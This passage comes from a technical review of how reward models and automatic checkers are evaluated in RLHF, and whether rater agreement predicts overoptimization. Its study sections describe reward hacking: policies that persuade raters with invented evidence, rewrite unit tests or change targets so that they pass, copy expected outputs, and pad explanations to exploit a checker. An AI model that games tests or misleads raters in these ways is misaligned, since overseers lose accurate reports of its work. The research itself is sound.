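The mismatch can be large. Suppose that one response in a thousand contains a trick that the proxy overrates by 3 points, and ignore differences among the other responses. Only 0.2% of random pairs include the trick, so getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test pairs. But the policy that maximizes proxy reward under a KL penalty of strength 0.3 makes the trick exp(3/0.3), or about 22,000, times more likely relative to everything else, so it would appear in 96% of responses.

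Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. In a simplified setting with one prompt, errors on responses that the starting policy rarely gives have a negligible effect on reinforcement learning. However, the guarantee covers a limited amount of training, because the threshold for how rare a response must be shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. A rare response that exploits an error can therefore still come to dominate the policy if training runs long enough.

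*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test with agreement held constant. One gold model labelled all the comparisons, and the proxies differed only in which responses they learned from. The training pairs for some prompts came from the starting policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses.

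| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Of the five proxies, the one trained without any of the policy's own responses ranks best on UltraFeedback but worst on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that proxies with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Agreement could not have revealed the problem, because the same gold model labelled everything. Anyone choosing a proxy with a benchmark built from other models' responses would have picked the wrong one.

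Testing on the policy's own responses doesn't always help. When Wen and colleagues did this, the correlation between accuracy and the outcome fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Their proxies differed in how many labels were wrong, which probably affected accuracy on every kind of response, whereas Razin and colleagues' proxies differed in coverage.

The quality of the test responses mattered more. The most informative comparisons were between a middling and a poor response for best-of-n, and between a very good and a middling response for PPO. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimizes more aggressively, so more of the responses the proxy scores are already good.

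### Designing a better accuracy test

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for comparisons on which accuracy does track overoptimization. They chose school mathematics because people don't disagree about whether an answer is correct, so conflicting preferences could not explain a weak forecast of overoptimization. They used 14 public reward models trained on different data, so they fixed the standard for judging results but not the labels behind each model.

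For each reward model they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted the 2022 law for best-of-n to both the proxy score and the true score. They then defined the degree of overoptimization as

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-score curve)

Despite its name, γ measures the gap between the proxy and true scores, not a decline in the true score. If the true score is always half the proxy score, γ is 1 even though more optimization always raises both.

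Across the reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO. Measuring γ requires over 500,000 scored responses per reward model and a way to check every answer, so Kim and colleagues tested 16 less demanding designs. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that each design explained, for a policy specialized in mathematics and for a general one.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r², specialized policy | r², general policy |
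|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

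The top row is the mathematics part of RewardBench, which is almost useless for this purpose. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could pass or fail on style without judging the mathematics. The last two designs count a comparison as correct only if every right solution outscores every wrong one. This makes a single overrated wrong solution more likely to show up, much as best-of-n does.

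Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only for its correlation with γ. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for results after PPO, while another design reached 0.83 for results after PPO. With 14 reward models, this difference could easily be chance, but the worry is reasonable because γ comes from best-of-n. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of proxy gave similar results under best-of-n according to a 13-billion-parameter gold model, but two of them quickly got worse under PPO.

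### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained on the same labels can score a new response differently because the labels don't fully determine its score. This differs from rater disagreement, which is variation in the judgements themselves. Statisticians call the uncertainty behind model disagreement epistemic and the uncertainty behind rater disagreement aleatoric.

If 1,000 raters compare the same two responses and split evenly, two raters picked at random agree only half the time. But the estimated difference in reward is zero, with a standard error of 1/√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.06, so reward models trained on these labels should score the two responses about equally. If raters instead agree unanimously about every pair of short responses but never see a long one, reward models can fit every label and still differ widely on long responses.

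More labels of the right kind reduce disagreement between models, but they don't make the raters agree. Rater disagreement and model disagreement are still connected, because random rater mistakes make the rewards less certain, much as losing data would.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same labels can differ. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labelled data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses,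 they picked different ones more than half the time.

As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models disagreed more and more about how to rank the policy's new responses, especially if the KL penalty was weak or the models had different pretraining. Their held-out accuracy had given no reason to prefer one over another.

Measuring model disagreement requires training several reward models but no new labels, so a developer can keep measuring it on whatever the policy writes during optimization. However, two models whose scores for a prompt differ only by a constant would seem to disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

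They also combined five models at a time. For the Reddit summaries, averaging five models with different pretraining gave a 90% win rate over the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of these models' errors. Pretraining is also expensive, and few developers would do it five times just for this purpose.

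### When reward models share an error

Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues give several examples:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their responses as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post.
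- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

A simple model shows why disagreement misses such errors. Write the error of model i on some response as c + e_i, where c is common to all the models and e_i is specific to one. Disagreement measures only the variance of e_i. Averaging m models leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(e)/m

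If the models share half their error variance, averaging five of them removes 40% of the total, and averaging more can't remove more than half. Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance doesn't remove the shared error either, because both methods correct only for differences between the models.

Shared errors are most likely far from the labelled responses, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, five versions of the linear proxy for response length, each trained on a different sample of short responses, would all give higher scores to longer responses without limit. Agreement between models is therefore not sufficient either, because models, like raters, can share a mistake and agree perfectly while being wrong.

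Ensemble disagreement has also failed to improve the choice of which comparisons to label next. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that picking the comparisons an ensemble was least certain about worked no better than picking at random. They suspected the cause was the pretrained model that all the members shared. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. This distribution could still be narrow around the wrong reward for an unfamiliar response, unless something in the training widens it for such responses.

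### The spread of proxy scores

The spread is the variance of the proxy's scores across a policy's responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. It is the easiest of these measurements to make, because it needs only one reward model and a sample of responses, without labels. Comparing the spread between reward models requires a common scale for their scores, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

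Spread affects how quickly reinforcement learning improves the policy. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Training changes the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the probability of the response, r(y) is its proxy score and r̄ is the policy's average proxy score. If all the likely responses score about the same, the policy hardly moves. Writing g(y) for the gold score and ḡ for its average, the average gold score initially rises at the rate

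sum over all y of π(y)² × (r(y) − r̄) × (g(y) − ḡ)

A more accurate reward model can be worse for training a policy. Suppose the policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 equally often and almost never gives answer 4.

| | Gold score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Answer 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
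| Initial rise in gold score | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.028 |

Proxy A ranks every pair correctly, but most of its score range separates answer 4 from the rest. Proxy B misranks answers 2 and 3, yet it improves the policy five times as fast. With enough training, the policy would learn to give answer 1 under either proxy. Proxy A's disadvantage depends on the optimizer. An algorithm that divided each prompt's scores by their standard deviation would remove it, and it disappears under best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

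Razin and colleagues prove a more general version for language models. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower limit on training time tenfold. They also prove that, for policies with one logit per response, training on a perfectly accurate proxy can be arbitrarily slow, while training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast. The inaccurate proxy only has to score one good response far above all the others.

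To test this, they compressed the gold scores without changing their order and used the result as a sixth reward model, alongside the five they had trained on the gold model's labels. Its accuracy was 100% and its variance 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate proxies. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

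Those correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to separate accuracy from spread. The other five rank in the same order by spread as by accuracy on the policy's responses. So the experiment shows that accuracy and spread can rank reward models differently, but not that they often do when the models are trained the usual way.

A wide spread in a reward model's scores does not mean that training against it is safe. During the first couple of passes, training against a proxy sometimes raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the proxies' gold scores levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate test of four public reward models, training against the one with the widest spread raised that model's own score the most for every starting policy, but the model was inaccurate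 and the gold score did not rise to match. The best of the four also depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of them held for every policy.

An error in the proxy can even speed up training. Suppose the starting policy gives a bad answer worth 0 in 50% of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 49% and an excellent one worth 1 in 1%. Under the gold reward, the logit of the mediocre answer initially grows about 16 times as fast as that of the excellent one, because the mediocre answer is so much more common. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on such answers for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0 would avoid this. Shang and colleagues used the analysis to design versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation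 could still be weak.

### What each measurement adds to agreement

Agreement describes the labels before any model has learned from them. Accuracy reflects how much the proxy learned, so it could show that 2,000 perfectly consistent comparisons were too few. Model disagreement can indicate that the policy has moved to responses the labels barely cover. The spread helps predict how far a given number of training steps will move the policy, which matters because a proxy that is useful for a short run can become harmful in a longer one.

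None of these measurements reliably detects an error that all the reward models share and the test comparisons don't cover. Optimizing a policy and judging the results can expose such an error. But in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call a full training run prohibitively expensive and try to predict its outcome from cheaper tasks.

Even a full training run may not reveal a failure if the same kind of human approval supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that failures in training and evaluation are then correlated. For example, if raters all prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, they will agree, the reward models will predict their choices accurately, and the raters will score the finished policy highly.

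## Whether the result carries over to human raters and automatic checkers

A proxy can mislead a policy because it has mislearned correct labels, or because the labels it learned are wrong. If the label reward is the reward that the labels express, the proxy's error on any response is the sum of two differences:

proxy score − true reward = (proxy score − label reward) + (label reward − true reward)

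In the 2022 experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true reward. The labels therefore matched the true reward by construction, and every failure that Gao and colleagues observed came from a reward model that had mislearned the labels. With human raters, there can be large differences both between the reward model and the labels and between the labels and the true reward.

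Wrong labels can cause the true reward to decline even if the proxy learns them perfectly. Suppose the true reward for a response of x hundred words is again x − x²/8, which peaks at 400 words. All the raters like long responses slightly too much, so their labels follow x − x²/12, which peaks at 600 words. As the policy moves from 400 words to 600, the raters' reward rises from 2.67 to 3 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.5. The raters agree on every comparison, the proxy predicts every held-out label, and proxies trained from different seeds all give the same scores.

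Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest responses will tend to correct a proxy that has learned the wrong lesson from correct labels, but it won't fix a mistake the raters share, because they will repeat it in the new comparisons.

### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real raters because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Their gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 networks, so they probably had some errors in common. Let c be an error that both networks tend to make relative to people, e an error peculiar to the proxy, and g a quirk of the gold model that the proxy fails to learn. If the three are independent, the variance of the proxy's error is

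measured against the gold model: Var(e) + Var(g)

measured against people: Var(e) + Var(c)

The experiment understates the problem if the errors shared by the proxy and gold models are larger than the gold model's own quirks, and overstates it if they are smaller. If both models overrate confident prose, for example, the gold score won't reveal the error. The riddle about something full of holes shows the effect of a quirk, since a proxy that correctly ranked the sponge above the pothole would have lost gold reward. Gao and colleagues don't estimate either variance, but the shared errors are probably larger, because reward models with the same pretraining often make the same mistakes.

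The gold reward is also easier to learn than human judgment. A network with 6 billion parameters computes it from the text of the prompt and response, so a large enough proxy could in principle match it exactly. But people may look up a fact or run a program before they decide, and a proxy without that information can't reproduce their judgments. This is another reason to think the synthetic result understates how badly a proxy learns labels.

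A single deterministic labeller also stands in for a whole population. Real raters make random errors, which act much like a loss of data, so results from noise-free labels are optimistic. Raters also differ in taste, so no single reward describes them all. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a policy optimized for the majority gives everyone short answers. The policy would get a high gold score if that score follows the majority, even though 40% of people would have preferred long answers.

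Near-ties have the opposite effect. The gold model gives them firm labels, whereas people would split almost evenly. The experiment may therefore overstate the problem for datasets that keep every vote, since a proxy could learn from the split how small the differences are. Most datasets contain only a few votes per comparison, though, and a majority label hides the split. When the population splits 60–40, the majority of three raters contradicts the population's preference 35% of the time, and nothing in the resulting label shows that the comparison was close.

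The most important omission is the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues describe this gap as "not captured" and call it the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters could have agreed perfectly that it was grasping the ball when it wasn't. If the gold score is meant to represent human intent, leaving this gap out can only make the synthetic results look better than real training.

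The policies were also weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues did not expect them to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating to systems that could. They also saw visually similar curves in the setting used for WebGPT, a question-answering model. This suggests that the decline is not specific to the InstructGPT prompts, but it doesn't address the gap between labels and intent.

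### Raters who approve wrong answers

Measuring how often labels are wrong requires tasks whose correct answers are known but hard for raters to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the policy wrote a program that counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests (34 on average).

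For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers to such questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two language models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers instead gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to all others.

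The policies had 7 billion parameters and were optimized with PPO. Thirty-five people judged the answers, and 10 students judged the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong responses that raters approved |
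|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies barely improved at the tasks, so most of the additional approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase cannot be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong.

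Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the raters' higher error rates either. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

The policies' mistakes were of a different kind after RLHF. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests and were harder to read. On the reading questions, the policies' answers contained invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but raters found it more convincing afterwards.

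In the programming task, different raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with the truth. If raters made their errors independently, the correlation between their verdicts would be only 0.49², or 0.24. The much higher figure of 0.63 suggests that they tended to misjudge the same programs.

With balanced labels and independent errors, a correlation of 0.63 between raters implies that each is wrong about 10% of the time. The measured error rate was 31.3% even before RLHF, so estimating it from agreement would have given a figure far too low.

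### Problems with the training setup

The study is weaker evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a policy. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading questions received the passage. During PPO, the reward models scored the policy's argument given only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

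The policy did not have much more information, because the code cut the passage off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both networks the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. The proxy score rose too, so there was no overoptimization.

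Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking in this setting entirely to the missing information, but their control run doesn't support this. When they withheld the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The newer model or the new prompt was therefore enough to prevent the decline, while the full passages account for most of the gain in accuracy. They could do only a few runs and didn't test the model and the prompt separately.

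Wen, Zhong and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had restricted the information deliberately, because real raters also lack the time to check long texts. That is a reasonable scenario to study, but the original paper doesn't mention the restriction and presents the setup as standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large, though they still consider the underlying risk plausible. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policies, for which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

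The failure in the reading experiment now looks mainly like the reward model learning the wrong thing from its labels. A reward model that never receives the passage cannot learn to reward correct answers, however accurate its training labels are. In the human study, the resulting arguments also persuaded people. If a developer had asked those raters to label the trained policy's responses for another round of RLHF, many of the new labels would have been wrong.

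The programming experiment is closer to a case of wrong labels, because it had no learned reward model. Two easy tests checked each program, and the same program always got the same result. The policy got better at passing the tests without getting much better at the task.

### A checker that the policy can edit

Many developers now train policies directly on the verdicts of automatic checkers, such as unit tests or programs that compare an answer with a reference. Unlike the gold-model experiments, this setup has no proxy that could mislearn the labels, so if optimization raises the reward and lowers true quality, some of the verdicts must be wrong. A deterministic checker also gives the same verdict whenever it checks the same answer, so training on one is a clean test of whether consistent verdicts are enough to prevent this failure.

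In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where the two kinds of success are easy to tell apart. The policy has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, a correct answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The policy receives two files and can edit both. One has the problem and a blank for the expression, and the other has the test.

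The training reward depends on whether the test passes, so a policy can earn it by solving the problem, by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. To measure true success, the researchers checked the expression against the original numbers and target, and they never used the result for training. They counted a response as reward hacking if it passed the test but failed this check.

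Only two of eight models learned to hack when the researchers trained them with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then tried a common preliminary step, fine-tuning the policy on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating, which o4-mini occasionally did when it couldn't find a real solution.

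| Policy | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Reward hacking | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 60.7% | Changed the target |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solutions with 1.2% cheating | 96.3% | Rewrote the test |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Solutions with 1.2% cheating | Near zero | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same solutions, cheating removed | Near zero | – |

The first two figures are for policies that always chose the most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, they were 60.0% and 85.0%. In the last row, the policy's true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any condition the researchers tried for this model.

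All four policies trained against the same test, yet they ranged from almost never hacking it to almost always hacking it. The two rows for Qwen2.5-7B differ only in whether the fine-tuning data included the cheating. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. In all three small models they tested, hacking began later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

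The habit also carried over to tasks where the policy could not edit the checker. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the policies a few of the tests and hid the rest. Among the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, the share produced by cheating, such as copying expected outputs into the code, rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. These figures are less certain than those for the arithmetic problems because another language model identified the cheating. That model's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial, with kappas of 0.60 to 0.81.

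*Countdown-Code* is an imperfect example of labels that are consistently wrong. The test was correct when the policy received it, and its verdicts became wrong only because the policy changed the files. A developer could prevent this hack by making the test and the problem read-only. The experiment shows that a repeatable verdict can stop measuring what it was designed to measure, but it does not show that a policy can exploit a checker it cannot alter.

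### Fixed checkers with systematic errors

A checker can also make the same errors throughout training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines a fixed checker that gives the wrong reward to every response with a certain property. The paper reports that such errors can slow training, make it plateau or make it collapse, depending on which responses the checker gets wrong. The overall error rate is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

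When a checker accepts wrong responses, the policy may learn to produce more of them, whereas rejecting correct responses deprives the policy of useful feedback but doesn't reward wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, false rejections can slow learning or cause a plateau, although policies sometimes find a way around them. In one case, a checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

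Even false acceptances are not always harmful. The synthesis describes programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions. This inflated the training reward, but over 800 training steps the policy did not produce more of the wrongly accepted solutions, and its accuracy on new problems did not change. In another study, the reference answers for mathematics problems included mistakes that the model tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Consistently wrong verdicts therefore create a risk of failure, but they cause it only if the policy can find and repeat the responses they favor.

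Wrong verdicts are common even in tests that experts have reviewed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports, in which hidden tests decide whether a model's fix works. Three software engineers checked each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

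In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. A model that fixed the bug correctly but gave the function another name would fail every time the test was run.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision. These audits concern tests used for evaluation, so they don't measure what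 would happen if a developer trained a policy on the tests' verdicts.

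## The case for and against agreement as a sufficient predictor

The experiments with gold reward models lead to a short argument against forecasting failure from rater agreement alone.

1. Agreement was perfect in every run with noise-free labels, because a single fixed model supplied them.
2. At the same amount of optimization, some of these runs overoptimized and others did not.
3. A measurement that has the same value in every run cannot separate the failures from the successes.
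4. Other measurements, such as the proxy's size and the number of comparisons, did separate them.
5. Agreement was therefore not a sufficient predictor in these runs.

Premise 1 equates one consistent labeller with many raters who agree. That seems fair, because a proxy learns only from the labels. A thousand people who all gave the gold model's labels would have produced the same proxy and, if they also shared the gold reward, the same failures.

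Premise 2 depends on what counts as failure. If a run counts as a failure whenever its gold score would eventually fall, the laws that Gao and colleagues fitted imply that every proxy with a positive b fails. Every run would then have the same outcome, and agreement would predict it as well as anything else could. The argument works only if failure means a decline in the gold score within a stated amount of optimization. Developers need this form of forecast because they all stop optimizing at some point.

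Premises 3 and 4 show that a forecaster who knows only the agreement predicts failure less accurately than one who also knows the proxy's size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small proxies fail 90% of the time and large ones 10%, and that half the proxies are small. A forecaster who knows only that agreement is perfect has to give every run a 50% chance of failure, for an average squared error of 0.25. One who also knows the size can forecast 90% for small proxies and 10% for large ones, which lowers the error to 0.09.

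The argument needs premise 4 because outcomes can also vary by chance. Coste and colleagues found that proxies trained from different random seeds differed in whether they overoptimized. That finding alone shows only that agreement doesn't determine the outcome, since nobody could have used the seed to predict which proxies would fail. The effect of proxy size is different because a developer knows the size before training starts.

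### What follows for the three claims

The argument refutes the claim that full agreement rules out failure. One overoptimized proxy with noise-free labels is enough for that.

The results with noise-free labels also count against the claim that no other measurement improves the forecast once agreement is known. They cannot test a narrower claim, that other measurements matter at 100% agreement but add little at the 60 to 75% typical of people. But Coste and colleagues also trained proxies with 25% of the labels flipped, and at that fixed flip rate single proxies overoptimized under best-of-n while cautious ensembles did not.

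The remaining claim, that higher agreement goes with less failure when other things are equal, is left open. The variation in outcomes across many training runs has two parts:

total variance = variance between agreement levels + average variance within a level

An experiment with only noise-free labels can measure the variance of outcomes at full agreement, but not the variance between agreement levels. Suppose outcomes have a variance of 4 at every agreement level. Agreement then explains 20% of the total variance if the averages for different levels have a variance of 1, and 90% if they have a variance of 36. The 2022 experiment is compatible with both, so it does not show that agreement hardly matters.

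### Comparing tasks at a fixed budget

One reply is that proxy size and the number of comparisons depend on the training run, while agreement depends on the task and its raters. A developer choosing between two tasks to train on would presumably use about the same proxy size and number of comparisons for either, so agreement might be all that distinguishes them.

This reply narrows the claim considerably, since the forecast now requires both the agreement and the budget. It still fails in the example where only the length of a response matters. If x is the length in hundreds of words, noise-free labels for lengths from 0 to 3 are identical whether the gold reward is x or x − x²/8. Two tasks with these rewards would therefore produce the same proxy and the same policy, and no statistic computed from the labels, including agreement, can distinguish the tasks. Yet if that policy writes 800 words,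 its gold reward is 8 in one task and 0 in the other.

Training runs with language models support the same conclusion. Razin and colleagues kept the gold model fixed and varied only which responses their proxies learned from, and this changed how well the proxies trained a policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, instead varied the rule that a checker applies. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter language model, cites features of a request, such as the tool or the user's role, to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so they could compute exactly which features mattered. An explanation earns a high true reward if it cites those features and no others.

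Each training run started from the same policy and lasted 150 steps, using either the exact reward or one of several simplified checkers. Each checker in this table always gives the same score to the same explanation. Selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The starting policy's true reward was 0.731.

| Checker | Selection error | True reward after training |
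|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.871 |
| Cannot distinguish certain related features | 0.030–0.048 | 0.806–0.844 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |

The policy exploited the last checker by padding its explanations with irrelevant features, which the checker did not penalize. One late explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. The checker's score reached 0.940. In replications with other models and software, this checker did worse than the exact reward in all 10 runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, although the size of the loss varied. Every checker in the original comparison had the same budget and equally repeatable verdicts, so neither factor can explain the differences. However, these experiments used no learned proxy, so the failures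 came from the checkers' rules and not from mislearned labels.

### When agreement does vary

A defender of agreement can also cite the flipped-label experiments, in which Dubois and colleagues saw a decline only after adding enough noise. These experiments support the claim that higher agreement reduces failure, other things being equal. They don't show that agreement is sufficient to predict failure, because a factor can have a real effect and still leave most of the outcome unexplained.

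*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from one of two language models that checked responses against a list of criteria. The weaker checker matched the majority vote of a reference panel 76 to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. With the weaker checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger checker reduced the hacking, but the panel still rejected some of the policy's newly earned credit. These percentages measure agreement with a reference standard, which is closer to accuracy than to agreement between raters, and the two checkers probably differed in other ways too.

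The relationship can reverse across different kinds of checker. Arunkumar and colleagues also built an inconsistent checker by randomly changing which features it counted as cited. With a 30% chance of changing each feature, its selection error was 0.308, worse than the 0.208 of the consistent checker that the policy exploited by padding. In their training runs, random noise weakened the signal and reduced true reward somewhat, but it didn't lead the policy to pad. Only checkers that ignored irrelevant features rewarded padding, and those checkers were perfectly repeatable.

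### Is high agreement necessary?

If random noise mainly weakens the signal, low agreement need not be a serious problem for a developer who can afford more labels. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) examined whether this holds for text classifiers. Computational linguists at the time widely took a kappa of 0.8 to guarantee that hand-labelled data was good enough, and tolerated values from 0.67 to 0.8. The rule went back to a remark by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff about correlating two hand-coded variables. It applied only when the disagreement was random, which the field often forgot.

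Reidsma and Carletta simulated data for which they knew the correct labels. Each of 3,000 items had one of five labels and a single feature with five possible values, and they varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on the corrupted labels of 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. Outside a simulation, only the test against corrupted labels is possible.

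When the coder's mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than it appeared, because the test counted some of its correct answers as mistakes. The network had learned to ignore the coder's errors even at very low kappas.

The result reversed when the simulated coder overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, so at low kappas its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. The kappa at which this began depended on how strongly the feature predicted the label.

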